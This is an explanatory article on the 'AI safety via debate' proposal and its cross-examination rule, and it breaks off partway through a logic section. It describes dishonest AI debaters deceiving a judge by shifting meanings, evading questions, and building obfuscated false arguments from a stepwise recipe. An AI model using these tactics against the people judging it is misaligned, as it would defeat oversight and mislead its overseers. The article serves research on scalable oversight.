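# Cross-Examination in AI Debate When the Dishonest Debater Cannot Find Its Own Flaw

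## How debate works and what cross-examination adds

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers their human supervisors cannot check. Two systems, normally copies of one model, argue for their answers before a judge, whose verdict rewards the winner at the loser's expense. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI. Cross-examination, added to the rules in late 2019, lets each debater question saved copies of its opponent and quote the answers to the judge. These copies have no access to anything that happened after they were saved. Some researchers also use "debate" for a technique in which several models discuss a problem and vote on the answer, without a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes that technique from the one described here.

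### Why two experts are easier to judge than one

Developers commonly train AI systems to produce answers that people rate highly. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Writeup* (2020), the OpenAI team's report on its debate research, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the case where people can't to hiring a physicist and paying according to how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist's only incentive is to give answers that look right.

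Debate changes the judge's task by adding a second expert who has an interest in exposing the first. Irving and colleagues use the board game Go as a model. A novice cannot assess a move by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, but can ask another copy of the program for the best reply, then for a reply to that, and so on until the game ends and the novice only has to count the score. A debate in words about where to go on holiday could work the same way. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might feel sure of the answer after any of these statements and be wrong, so the debate runs until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

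The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues treat whether that claim holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges agreed in discussion that a lone expert felt considerably harder to judge than two opposed ones, because they could not tell whether the lone expert was lying. This gives the claim some support, though it is only the judges' impression.

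The verdict matters mainly as a training signal. Over many debates a model learns what wins, and if honest answers reliably win, it learns to give them. Once in use, it can answer without a debate. A single debate is much weaker evidence that the winning answer is correct. Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview for his podcast AXRP that one side's victory is evidence for its answer only if the other side was bringing up the relevant criticisms.

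### One debate from top claim to leaf

Debate uses recursion to handle arguments that are too long for a judge to check in full. The debaters narrow the dispute to one subclaim, then to one of its subclaims, and so on until what remains is small enough for the judge to check.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with the false claim that nine primes are 20 or smaller. (There are eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19.) The dishonest debater has to support its claim by splitting the range in two and giving a count for each part, and the honest debater picks the part to dispute. Followed down to single numbers, the debate could run like this:

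| Claim in dispute | Subclaims offered in support | What the honest debater disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 primes from 1 to 20 | 5 from 1 to 10; 4 from 11 to 20 | 5 from 1 to 10 |
| 5 primes from 1 to 10 | 3 from 1 to 5; 2 from 6 to 10 | 2 from 6 to 10 |
| 2 primes from 6 to 10 | 1 from 6 to 8; 1 from 9 to 10 | 1 from 9 to 10 |
| 1 prime from 9 to 10 | 9 is prime; 10 is not | 9 is prime |

The judge now has to decide whether 9 is prime, sees that it is three times three, and rules against the dishonest debater without having counted the primes up to 20. The dishonest debater could have put its surplus prime somewhere else but could not have removed it, because if the total is too high and the two parts add up to the total, at least one part is also too high. If the parts had not added up, the honest debater would have disputed the addition instead.

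The top claim, its subclaims, their subclaims and so on form an argument tree, which ends in leaves that the debater does not divide further. A flaw is either a false leaf, such as "9 is prime", or a step where the subclaims do not imply the claim above them. The debate follows only one path through the tree, but if a capable opponent fails to reach a flaw along it, that is evidence that the whole tree is sound.

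Debate saves the judge far more work on larger questions. Irving and colleagues describe the same debate over the primes up to 2ⁿ. Each round halves the range, so about thirty rounds take the debaters from a billion numbers to one, and the judge needs only addition, subtraction and one test of whether a number is prime. But the honest debater must know in every round which half contains the error, which is trivial for numbers up to 20 but may not be for a much larger range.

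### The rules of 2020

In the second half of 2019, the OpenAI team tested debate with people standing in for the AI systems. Two debaters who understood a confusing physics problem argued about it before a judge who did not, with one defending the right answer and the other a worse one. Free-form debate worked badly because a dishonest debater could ignore a question, or claim not to understand it and ask another, and the judge lost track of which objections had been answered. The team responded by adding recursion to the rules.

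In each round, both debaters simultaneously write an argument of two to four claims. Each argument is limited to 250 characters, including the claim it supports, and each debater then has another 250 characters for objections to the other's argument. A debater either concedes an objection, which then becomes part of its own argument, or challenges it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. When the debate reaches a fixed depth or no challenged objection remains, the judge reads the final round, with the earlier rounds as context, and decides who won it. The winner of that round wins the debate.

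The judge does not choose where the debate goes next. Barnes told Filan that a judge listening to two physicists accuse each other of a mistake could only guess which accusation to pursue, whereas the debaters know which mistake is real. Under the mechanism she described in 2021, a debater can choose which branch to pursue in exchange for a small deduction from its score, which an honest debater recovers when it reaches the flaw. The 2020 rules did not specify who chose, and in its trials the team let the dishonest debater choose, to test the method under hard conditions.

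The judge also assumes that at least one of the two debaters is perfectly honest. The judge therefore counts a claim as true if both debaters accept it, and a debater loses if there is convincing evidence that it has lied or misled. This means the judge doesn't have to weigh two large arguments against each other. It also means that an argument stands if the opponent cannot show a flaw in it.

Recursion exposed ambiguity as a new weakness. Within the short character limit, a dishonest debater could make a claim that was true in one sense but supported its conclusion only in another, then choose whichever sense suited the part of the argument under attack. The judge could not just punish vagueness, because an honest debater under the same limit sometimes had to be vague too.

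Barnes told Filan that she first wanted each debater to write down in advance every claim it might need. That proved hopeless because the tree of possible disputes is far too large to write out. Paul Christiano mentioned the difficulty to Chelsea Voss, who suggested questioning a version of the debater that lacks the later knowledge.

Under the team's rules, a debater can ask a question instead of making an argument. The question must be about an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer, and the organisers put it to a frozen copy of the debater who wrote that text, as that debater was immediately after writing it. The question and answer are each limited to 200 characters, and both go into the transcript in place of an argument, with a note of who was questioned. The exchange happens outside the main debate and takes none of the judge's time until a debater quotes it. *An overview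 of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a simple case, in which one debater questions a copy of the other from two moves earlier and the judge can see the answers.

A debater may ask copies of its opponent the same question a moderate number of times (the rules suggest ten) and choose which answer to show the judge. Repetition is useful because a copy with no settled answer may answer differently each time. However, the answer the judge sees may not be the usual one. The dishonest debater can also choose among its opponent's answers, so an honest debater is safe only if its own copies answer consistently.

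The frozen copy has no information about which branch the debate took, so when it is asked whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5, it cannot tell which reading will turn out to be convenient. If the copies give the same answer whichever part of the argument is under dispute, the opponent can hold the debater to that answer.

### Frozen copies and what they buy

A cross-examiner cannot question a copy of a human debater from earlier in the debate. A person asked about a remark from ten minutes ago remembers what has been said since and can shape the answer to fit. The OpenAI team noted that it could not make real copies of people, so it had to devise substitutes for its human debates.

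Restoring a language model to an earlier point in a debate takes almost no compute. The model's weights stay fixed during the debate, and its only information about the debate is the text in its context, the input it reads before producing each reply. Keeping that text up to the statement in question and deleting the later messages therefore restores the debater as it was at that point. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) makes the same observation about a slightly broader deletion, noting that one can run several copies of a model or, with less compute, query a single model with the previous debate messages removed.

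In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe a form of cross-examination in which a debater can at any point erase its opponent's memory of the current debate and ask it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false. The questioner brings the answer back into the main debate, where the opponent is penalised for contradicting it. This discourages what they call path-dependent lying, which is claiming that a proposition is true along one path through the argument tree and false along another.

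Early evidence suggested that a dishonest player does worse when it has to fix its lie in advance. Irving and colleagues tested a miniature debate in which two players, one honest, took turns revealing real pixels from an image of a handwritten digit. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each image and named the right digit 59.4% of the time when those pixels were random. When the dishonest player had to name its false digit before the first move, the honest player won 88.9% of the games. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the dishonest player, so that it could switch lies during the game, the honest player won 74.4%. With four pixels, the two figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. The experimenters credited the committed player with a win if any of the nine possible lies would have worked, so it did not lose by picking a poor lie. Pixels cannot be false or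 ambiguous, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to arguments in words, but cross-examination relies on the same disadvantage for the dishonest player.

Cross-examination also makes debate more powerful in theory. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. They proved that optimal play then gives correct answers to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Memory is the limit because the judge reads a transcript of limited length. Cross-examination raises the limit to NEXP, a class believed to be larger, which contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Roughly, this is because a debater can now commit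 to an account far longer than any transcript. The account consists of the answers that copies of the debater would give, and the opponent can see any one of those answers by asking a copy.

Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues object that this leaves open whether real models could play the honest strategy, and whether a dishonest debater gains an advantage once computing power is limited.

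Their own work also changed the meaning of "cross-examination". Their formal definition still has independent copies that cannot communicate, and it lets the judge question them too. But in the simplest protocol they build on it, one debater writes out an entire computation, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that place. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses "cross-examination" for this pointing, and in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) the cross-examiner is the debater that accepts each step or aborts and disputes it. These later protocols do not involve extracting an admission. The 2020 method does, but it also ends with a debater pointing to a flaw.

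Under the reasoning behind the 2020 method, a dishonest debater has two options. It can answer inconsistently, in which case the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction, or it can commit to every detail of a false argument, in which case the honest debater attacks the flaw. The second case assumes that the honest debater can find the flaw once the details are fixed. Barnes and colleagues closed their 2020 work with the worry that a dishonest debater might offer an argument too long or confusing for either side to understand. Such an argument might contain a false step that even the dishonest debater could not locate. Copies of that debater would have no reason to change their answers about any step and no inconvenient fact about any step to conceal, so it is unclear what questioning them would reveal.

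## How questioning copies traps a debater that changes its story

Barnes and colleagues designed cross-examination to catch a liar that shifts its meaning to suit whichever part of its argument is under attack. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. An argument for a false conclusion contains at least one flaw.
2. A frozen copy has no information about which branch of the argument the debaters went on to dispute.
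3. When the honest debater asks several copies what a claim means, or whether it is true, the copies therefore either give the same answer or give different ones.
4. If the answers differ, the honest debater can quote the conflict, and the judge rules against a debater that has evidently lied.
5. If the answers agree, they fix the content of the argument. The flaw then sits in a definite place, and the honest debater takes the dispute there.

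Step 1 is a matter of logic, but a vague claim can leave open where the flaw is. Suppose a claim is true on one reading but supports the conclusion only on another. Both readings leave a flaw somewhere, and the dishonest debater can always pick the reading that puts the flaw away from where the judge is about to look. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one whenever somebody challenges it.

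Before choosing what to dispute, the honest debater can ask a copy of its opponent which reading the opponent meant, and use the answer to locate the flaw. The answer also commits the opponent to that reading. If the opponent later changes it, the honest debater shows the judge the earlier answer. Putting the question to several copies also traps a debater that never settled on a reading, because the copies may contradict each other. Barnes and colleagues noted that debaters can also use this questioning to make each other take a position on any claim, and so build up a set of claims they agree on.

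They worked through the reasoning for ambiguities that one question can resolve, and called their extension of it to more serious ambiguities "hand-wavy". In the three examples that follow, the honest debater can find the flaw once the answers have pinned down the argument, as step 5 requires.

### "Between 5 and 10"

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It supports the claim by counting three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. The count up to 5 is correct. The error is in the second count if "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, and in the addition if it includes 5, because 5 is then counted twice.

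| Reading of "between 5 and 10" | Two primes between 5 and 10 | Three and two make five primes up to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5, up to and including 10 | False: only 7 | Sound: the ranges do not overlap |
| From 5 to 10, including both | True: 5 and 7 | Flawed: counts 5 twice |

In Barnes and colleagues' worked debate, the honest debater asks a frozen copy what "between 5 and 10" means, "using '<', '>' and '='", which leaves little room for a vague reply. The copy answers that it means above 5 and up to 10, so the honest debater disputes the second count and quotes the answer. The judge checks the numbers from 6 to 10 and finds one prime. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have disputed the addition instead.

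The copy may well guess why the honest debater is asking, because the question shows suspicion about the word "between". Guessing doesn't help, since the honest debater chooses the branch after hearing the answer, and the dishonest debater loses with either answer.

Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that frozen copies are not strictly necessary when a claim has only two possible readings, because the honest debater can ask in the open debate which one the opponent means. Copies matter more when the judge finds the ambiguity hard to follow, or when there are too many readings to sort out in the transcript.

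### The iceberg's displacement

One physics problem in the OpenAI team's trials involved an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub spills over. This is wrong because a floating object displaces its own weight of water, and the escaping air weighs almost nothing, so the total displacement does not change and nothing spills.

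The word "displacement" hides the error because it can refer to the ice alone or to the ice and air together. Suppose, with invented figures, that the ice weighs 1,000 kilograms and the bubble takes up 200 litres, all below the waterline. The iceberg displaces 1,000 litres of water, 800 by the ice and 200 by the bubble. Once the air has escaped and water has filled the hole, the iceberg floats lower and the ice alone displaces 1,000 litres. The displacement of the ice has risen by 200 litres, but the displacement of the ice and air together is still 1,000 litres.

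The dishonest debater can say it meant the ice if the honest debater disputes that the displacement increases, or the whole iceberg if the honest debater disputes that the water spills over. In the open debate, the honest debater can explain that its opponent has switched meanings. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations did not work reliably within a few hundred characters, even though volume and displacement are fairly familiar ideas, and expected worse results with unfamiliar ones.

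Under cross-examination the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice, and acts on the most common answer. The dishonest debater has three possible replies:

- If it says "only the ice", the increase is real but no longer supports the conclusion, because water spills only if the total displacement rises. The honest debater disputes the inference.
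- If it says "the ice and the air", the inference holds but the claim that the displacement increases is false. The honest debater disputes that claim, pointing out that the air does not sink lower in the water but leaves it.
- If it refuses to answer, or says that neither option is right, the honest debater rewords the question to meet the complaint. Should the refusals continue, it quotes them as evidence that its opponent is being evasive.

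The dishonest debater loses a particular step of its argument if it gives either of two of these replies, but if it refuses, it loses only credibility, which depends on the judge.

A reply of "neither" can also be honest, because the phrase might mean several other things that Barnes and colleagues list. The displacement could be the volume under the waterline or the volume that the ice's weight accounts for, "weight" itself has two meanings here, and the iceberg displaces a little air as well as water. Each independent two-way ambiguity doubles the number of possible readings but takes only one more question to settle. An argument with ten of them has 1,024 readings, and ten questions are enough to fix one.

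### A computation too large to show the judge

Only the third example needs copies, and it accounts for the theoretical gain from PSPACE to NEXP. Barnes and colleagues describe it abstractly as a computation that runs for exponential time and whose state (everything the computer is storing at a given moment) is longer than the whole debate transcript.

For example, a program might update a row of a million lamps for 2³⁰ steps, about a billion. At each step, every lamp switches on if exactly one of its neighbours was on before the step, and otherwise switches off. Both debaters have the starting row and a proposed final row, and the dishonest debater wrongly claims that the program ends with the proposed row. The judge can read only short descriptions such as "mostly on towards the left", each of which fits an enormous number of rows.

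If the rows were short, the dishonest debater could state each halfway row in full, and the debaters could halve the dispute as they did with the primes until they reached a single step. With rows this long, an honest debater without copies can manage one round. Under this rule, exactly one halfway row follows from the start and exactly one leads to the claimed end. These two rows differ in at least one lamp, because the claim is false, so the honest debater asks about that lamp. If the answer fits the row that follows from the start, the second half must contain an error. If it fits the row that leads to the claimed end, the first half must. (Barnes and colleagues print the two halves the other way round, which looks like a slip.)

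The method fails in the next round. Suppose the debaters now dispute the second half. The dishonest debater has fixed one lamp of the halfway row and left the other 999,999 open, apart from whatever the short description rules out. It can still choose among a vast number of halfway rows, each leading to a different row at the three-quarter mark. An answer about any one lamp at that mark therefore no longer shows which quarter contains the error, and Barnes and colleagues argue that no manageable number of questions would show it.

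Copies of the dishonest debater, frozen at the start of the debate, remove its freedom to change its story. The honest debater can ask a copy whether any given lamp is on at any given step, and the copy doesn't know which half, quarter or eighth of the computation was later disputed. Suppose that for every lamp and step, the copies give one answer more than half the time. Together, these majority answers describe the whole computation, about 10¹⁵ on-or-off values, though nobody has written them all down. The first row is correct and the last is wrong, so at some step a correct row must be followed by an incorrect one.

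The honest debater looks for that step by repeatedly halving the range where it could be. If the account's halfway row is correct, the error comes later, and if not, it has already happened. After thirty rounds the debaters are disputing one lamp that the account gets wrong in a single step. The judge needs to see only that lamp and its two neighbours one step earlier. Suppose both neighbours were off, so the lamp should be off, but the account has it on. If the dishonest debater repeats what its copies say, the judge sees that the step breaks the rule. If it claims instead that one neighbour was on, the honest debater asks ten copies from the start of the debate about that neighbour. Each is more than 50% likely to say "off", so the chance that none of them does is less than 1 in 1,024.

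The dishonest debater might have no usual answer for some lamp and give each reply half the time. The honest debater then only has to ask about that lamp until it gets two conflicting answers. The halving also makes the strong assumption that the honest debater can work out the correct rows and predict its opponent's answers. Barnes and colleagues suppose it can because the two debaters are copies of one model.

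### How often ten answers conflict

If each copy answers a yes-or-no question independently and gives its usual answer with probability *p*, then asking *n* copies reveals a contradiction with probability 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 2020 rules suggest ten attempts at a question.

| How often a copy gives its usual answer | Chance that ten answers include a contradiction |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% (511 in 512) |
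| 70% | 97% |
| 90% | 65% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

A debater that makes up its answers on the spot will almost certainly contradict itself. One that keeps to its story 90% of the time escapes about a third of the time, and the questioner would need 29 copies to have a 95% chance of catching it. If the debater keeps to its story 99% of the time, the questioner would need 299. But a debater this consistent has nearly settled on one account, so the honest debater can work from its usual answers, as with the lamps, and attack the flaw.

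The same figures apply to an honest debater whose copies are slightly unreliable. If each copy gives the right answer 99% of the time, ten copies contradict each other on about one question in ten. If ten different questions are each put to ten copies, the chance of at least one contradiction rises to 63%. Since the questioner picks which answer to quote, the judge might see only the one stray reply. Showing the judge a count of the answers would take little space and make it easier to tell such accidents from a debater that has no fixed story.

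A reader commenting on the work of Barnes and colleagues pointed out that a debater could ask a question so obscure and irrelevant to the dispute that two honest copies might well answer it differently. This trick would be decisive under the rule the reader was discussing, in which any mismatch loses the debate. A judge who asks whether the contradiction matters to the argument is partly protected against it.

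The calculation also assumes that copies answer independently. Developers can set a language model to always produce its most probable reply. Ten copies of that model would answer the same question identically, even if they had no reason to prefer that answer, so the questioner would have to vary the wording. *LM vs LM* (2023) reports examiners doing this without copies or a debate, when one language model questions another to find out whether a claim is false. The early models GPT-3 and ChatGPT asked six or seven questions on average, and in about half of the examinations they repeated or reworded an earlier question. In about half of the cases where the examiner correctly rejected a false claim, the examined model had also answered a follow-up question falsely. The same analysis suggests that some false claims are hard to expose because the model has many wrong facts that agree with one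 another.

Yes-or-no questions make contradictions easier to recognise, since nobody has to decide whether "dog" and "canine" are the same answer. A program can also write them. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) extracts simple statements from a model's explanation of its answer to a multiple-choice question, writes yes-or-no questions with the replies that would be consistent with the explanation, and compares those with the model's actual replies. However, a debater can arrange for all its copies to say "yes". Readers of the 2020 work suggested reversing some of the questions at random, so that one copy is asked "Is the lamp on?" and another "Is the lamp off?". A debater that always says "yes" then commits itself to "on" or "off" at random, and ten answers conflict 511 times out of 512.

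### Copies of people

The trap requires debaters to be committed to their answers, and the OpenAI team devised substitutes for copies that create this commitment between human debaters. Under one rule, if a debater's answer surprises its opponent, the two go back to the round the question was about, the debater settles how it will answer, and they replay the debate from there. If a debate ends without going back, each side could predict the opponent's answers it wanted to use, so both sides were in effect committed to them. The rule depends on good faith, because a losing debater could keep sending the debate back.

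Another rule uses teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while the other two debate and make notes that both debaters can read but the judge cannot. If a debater suspects that its opponent has adjusted an answer to suit the dispute, the opponent's teammate comes in, reads the debate only as far as the original statement, and answers the same question. The suspicious debater's teammate then guesses which answer came from the person who had been out of the room, and a correct guess wins the debate for their team. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this rule, and a reader noticed that a team expecting to lose should always demand the guess, since a blind guess is right half the time.

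*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano (December 2020), describes a simpler rule from the team's later work. A teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement answered the question directly. This gives debaters a reason to write clear notes about what they mean, and those notes let a person commit to an answer before knowing what the dispute will be about.

### The liar need not know where the flaw is

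None of these traps requires the dishonest debater to know which of its steps is false. Another comment on the 2020 work describes a guessing game that shows why. One player claims to be thinking of a word, and the other asks questions to narrow it down. The first player never chooses a word and only gives answers that some word would still fit. A single player who remembers every answer can do this indefinitely without contradicting itself, but separate copies that cannot hear one another can't, because they have no chosen word to refer to.

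The dishonest debater in the lamp example is in the same position if it has never worked out the rows and improvises. Even if it doesn't know where the computation would go wrong, the honest debater catches it, because its story has no settled content for its copies to agree on. If it does settle the content, catching it depends on whether the honest debater can find the error.

### Evasive answers

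A debater can also try to avoid committing to anything. Barnes and colleagues imagine an honest debater asking whether C is true and getting the reply that the claim "is framed in the wrong way". All ten copies might give this answer. They would then agree without committing to any part of the argument, so step 5 would give the honest debater nothing to attack.

Barnes and colleagues reply that the evasive debater has also given up the use of C. If it later relies on C, the honest debater quotes the copy that would not affirm it. A debater needs specific claims to reach a conclusion, so one that evades every question has nothing to argue from. It cannot easily evade only the dangerous questions either, because its copies cannot see the later dispute, so they do not know which questions those will be.

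The judge must then distinguish an evasive reply from a fair one. Some claims are neither true nor false, such as Barnes and Christiano's example, "The King of France is bald." To deal with such claims, the team had debaters argue about which of two answers to a question is better, instead of whether a claim is true. A debater that calls a question badly framed must persuade the judge that this is a better answer than its opponent's. Barnes and Christiano also credit the structured rounds with solving evasiveness, so cross-examination isn't the only safeguard against it.

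These replies are enough against a debater that evades every question. They are less convincing against one that gives definite answers to most questions and vague answers just often enough to blur the steps it needs to. Barnes and colleagues thought that any dishonest strategy that defeated cross-examination would probably combine evasion with inconsistency. They also worried that questioning might give a dishonest debater new ways to delay or confuse a debate until it ended in a draw.

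### A game without a stable strategy

Cross-examination rewards a debater for agreeing with its copies and for being unpredictable to its opponent. Barnes and colleagues suspected that a game with these incentives has no equilibrium, meaning that for any pair of strategies at least one side could gain by switching, and that training on it might produce strange or unstable behaviour as a result.

They illustrated the problem with rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of one another, teammates must make the same move or lose, and they cannot coordinate in secret from the other team. Score a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and count the game as a draw if both teams fail to match. Let *r*, *p* and *s* be the chances that the two opponents both play rock, both play paper or both play scissors, and let *m* be the chance that they fail to match. The average scores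 from always playing the same move are then:

- paper: *r* + *m* − *s*
- scissors: *p* + *m* − *r*
- rock: *s* + *m* − *p*

These add up to 3*m*, so at least one of them is *m* or more. If *m* is above zero, a team that always plays that move comes out ahead. If *m* is zero, the opponents always match. Without secret coordination, they can do that only by playing one fixed move, which another move beats every time. So whatever one team does, the other can find a reply that scores above zero. In an equilibrium, both teams would need an average score above zero, which is impossible because their scores add up to zero.

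The argument assumes that each team chooses for both its members. This is a reasonable picture of training, because one model supplies all the copies and an update changes them together. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) explains that a team whose members cannot communicate is equivalent to a single player who forgets, which game theorists call imperfect recall. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) gives an exact condition for an equilibrium to exist in two-player games where all forgetting comes down to players forgetting their own actions and each player randomises afresh at every decision. For games with imperfect recall in general, *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) proves that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in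 real numbers, even with two players whose interests are directly opposed, one of whom forgets nothing. Designers are therefore unlikely to find a quick test that works for any set of debate rules.

One remedy is to let teammates coordinate in secret. If they draw a move at random before they separate, they always match and play each move a third of the time, so no opponent can do better than break even against them. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* gives a method for finding equilibria of this kind, in which a player randomises once over complete plans. It converts the game into an equivalent one in which players don't forget. The computation is still NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

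In a debate, the counterpart of the secret draw would be a private note that the debater writes before making a statement and that all its later copies can read. The notes in the OpenAI team's human debates didn't work this way because the opponent could read them. Private notes would not obviously weaken the trap, because a debater that writes down what "between" means has committed to that meaning. But they would make it harder for the honest debater to predict its opponent's answers, so it would have to ask. That takes a question or two for one ambiguous word, but it could take up to thirty million questions for the lamps, where the honest debater would be comparing thirty halfway rows of a million lamps each with the correct ones.

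The instability also depends on neither side having a sure win. If the honest debater has a strategy that wins whatever its opponent does, that strategy is part of an equilibrium, because the dishonest debater gains nothing by switching strategies. In the three worked examples, the honest debater has such a strategy or something close to it. But debaters have not yet learned that strategy when training begins, so the objection is stronger against training than against the rules under ideal play.

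## How to build a false argument whose flaw its author cannot find

Cross-examination can establish exactly what a false argument claims, but the honest debater still has to find the flaw, and knowing that the conclusion is wrong may not be enough to find it. In any group of 367 people, at least two share a birthday, because a year has at most 366 days. Someone who claims that no two people in a particular group of 367 share a birthday must be wrong about at least one of its 67,161 pairs. An opponent who has never met these people can be certain of that without knowing which pair it is.

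Barnes and Christiano called false arguments that exploit this gap "obfuscated arguments". Geoffrey Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play in a debate might take more computing power than the debaters have. The new observation in 2020 was that people debating physics in ordinary language could often create this situation on purpose, and that the result was hard to distinguish from honest play.

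### What makes an argument obfuscated

Both debaters know that the conclusion of an obfuscated argument is wrong. Barnes and Christiano add these conditions:

- A small number of flawed steps is enough to make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that exploring it naively is unlikely to reach a flaw.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are.

A debater knows where the flaw is if, within its computing budget, it can name a flawed step clearly more often than chance. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets a similar standard for obfuscated arguments, requiring that finding the flaw be computationally intractable for both debaters. Shah and colleagues describe the purest case, in which one subclaim is false and the opponent can only guess at random which one it is. Whether an argument is obfuscated therefore depends on the debaters as well as the argument,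 and two professors might easily refute one that defeats two students.

The honest debater's best reply is that each step has a small chance of being wrong. But a dishonest debater can often say the same about an honest argument. If that argument is long and a few errors anywhere would invalidate it, the dishonest debater can claim that it probably contains a mistake, though nobody can say where.

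The honest debater could break this tie by convincing the judge that the opponent would have found a mistake if there had been one. Barnes and Christiano therefore add that an obfuscated argument works only when the honest debater can't do this. The claim may be false, or the honest debater may not know whether it is true. The honest debater may also know that it is true from an intuition built on many examples, which it can't pass on to the judge. The judge is left with a complicated argument and two estimates of how likely it is to contain a flaw. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and will almost always be correct if it is obfuscated.

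### The recipe

The general method for building such an argument is short:

1. Start with the answer to defend, which may or may not be true.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim would really help to support the answer, and that an honest debater might plausibly make it.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
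5. Defend whichever of these two claims the opponent disputes in the same way, and so on.

If the answer is wrong, the flaw is in the subclaim when the subclaim is false, and in the inference from it when the subclaim is true. When both debaters consider the subclaim 50% likely, the honest debater therefore has no reason to dispute the subclaim rather than the inference. If it disputes the inference, the dishonest debater can use the subclaim from then on. After many rounds, as Barnes and Christiano describe it, the dishonest debater is either defending something true or has collected many substantial false claims that it may assume, which make a false conclusion easy to defend.

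The subclaims don't have to be exactly 50% likely. Suppose there is one flaw, and in every round the honest debater picks the more suspicious of the two claims. Its chance of still being on the flaw's track after ten rounds depends on how often each pick is right:

| Chance that each pick is right | Chance of reaching the flaw after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% (1 in 1,024) |
| 60% | 0.6% |
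| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Even an honest debater that is right 70% of the time misses the flaw in 97 out of 100 debates. The dishonest debater needs to recognise questions it can't answer, but it doesn't need to know where the flaw is. If its opponent is a copy of the same model, the opponent probably can't answer those questions either.

### The factors of RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes that RSA Laboratories published as a factoring challenge. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether this number has any prime factors. The debaters can know that it does without finding one. If *n* is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. For 7, 2⁶ = 64, which leaves 1. For 15, 2¹⁴ = 16,384, which leaves 4, so 15 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 3 and 5. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*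 (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains Barnes and Christiano's example using the Miller-Rabin test, which refines this idea and is fast even for very large numbers. No known method of finding the factors is comparably fast.

The honest debater reports the result of such a test and supports it with a proof that the test works. The proof has two parts: a lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test always identifies composite numbers correctly. The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims of its own:

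- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false but not which. If it could reliably tell, it could factor the number. For example, 8,051 is composite, so it must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, which means between 2 and 89. Someone who can always name the half of a range that contains a factor would narrow this one to 46–89, 68–89, 79–89, 79–84, 82–84, 82–83 and finally 83, and 83 × 97 is 8,051. This takes seven correct answers, and factoring RSA-2048 the same way would take about 1,024.

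If X falls between the two primes, both claims are false and the honest debater can dispute either. This helps the honest debater for only one round, because each remaining range then contains a single factor. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a version in which the dishonest debater divides the range into many intervals at once and claims that none contains a factor. The dishonest debater can make these claims with almost no work. At most two of them are false, and the honest debater can find them only by checking every interval.

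Barnes and colleagues had described the same problem in general terms. Two debaters disagree about whether any string of ones and zeros has a certain property. The honest debater has an argument that such a string must exist. The dishonest debater claims that none exists and splits the strings into cases, for example by their first digit, then their second. If only one 40-digit string has the property, an honest debater that picks cases at random finds it about once in a trillion attempts.

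Barnes and Christiano offered RSA-2048 only as a simple illustration and did not expect it to cause real trouble, because the two arguments look different. The honest debater might persuade the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. The opponent's failure to find a mistake in the proof would then be good evidence that there is none, while a failure to find a factor would show very little. A judge could learn to reject arguments that rely on factoring. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which presented a new debate protocol, Barnes explained that debaters can use mathematical concepts to quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is correct, but have nothing similar for deciding which interval contains a factor.

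This defence is weaker for ordinary mathematics. Barnes and Christiano point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

### One false leaf in 2ᵈ

A construction in formal logic lets us prove exactly how many leaves are false. A ⇒ F means "if A, then F", and it counts as false only if A is true and F is false.

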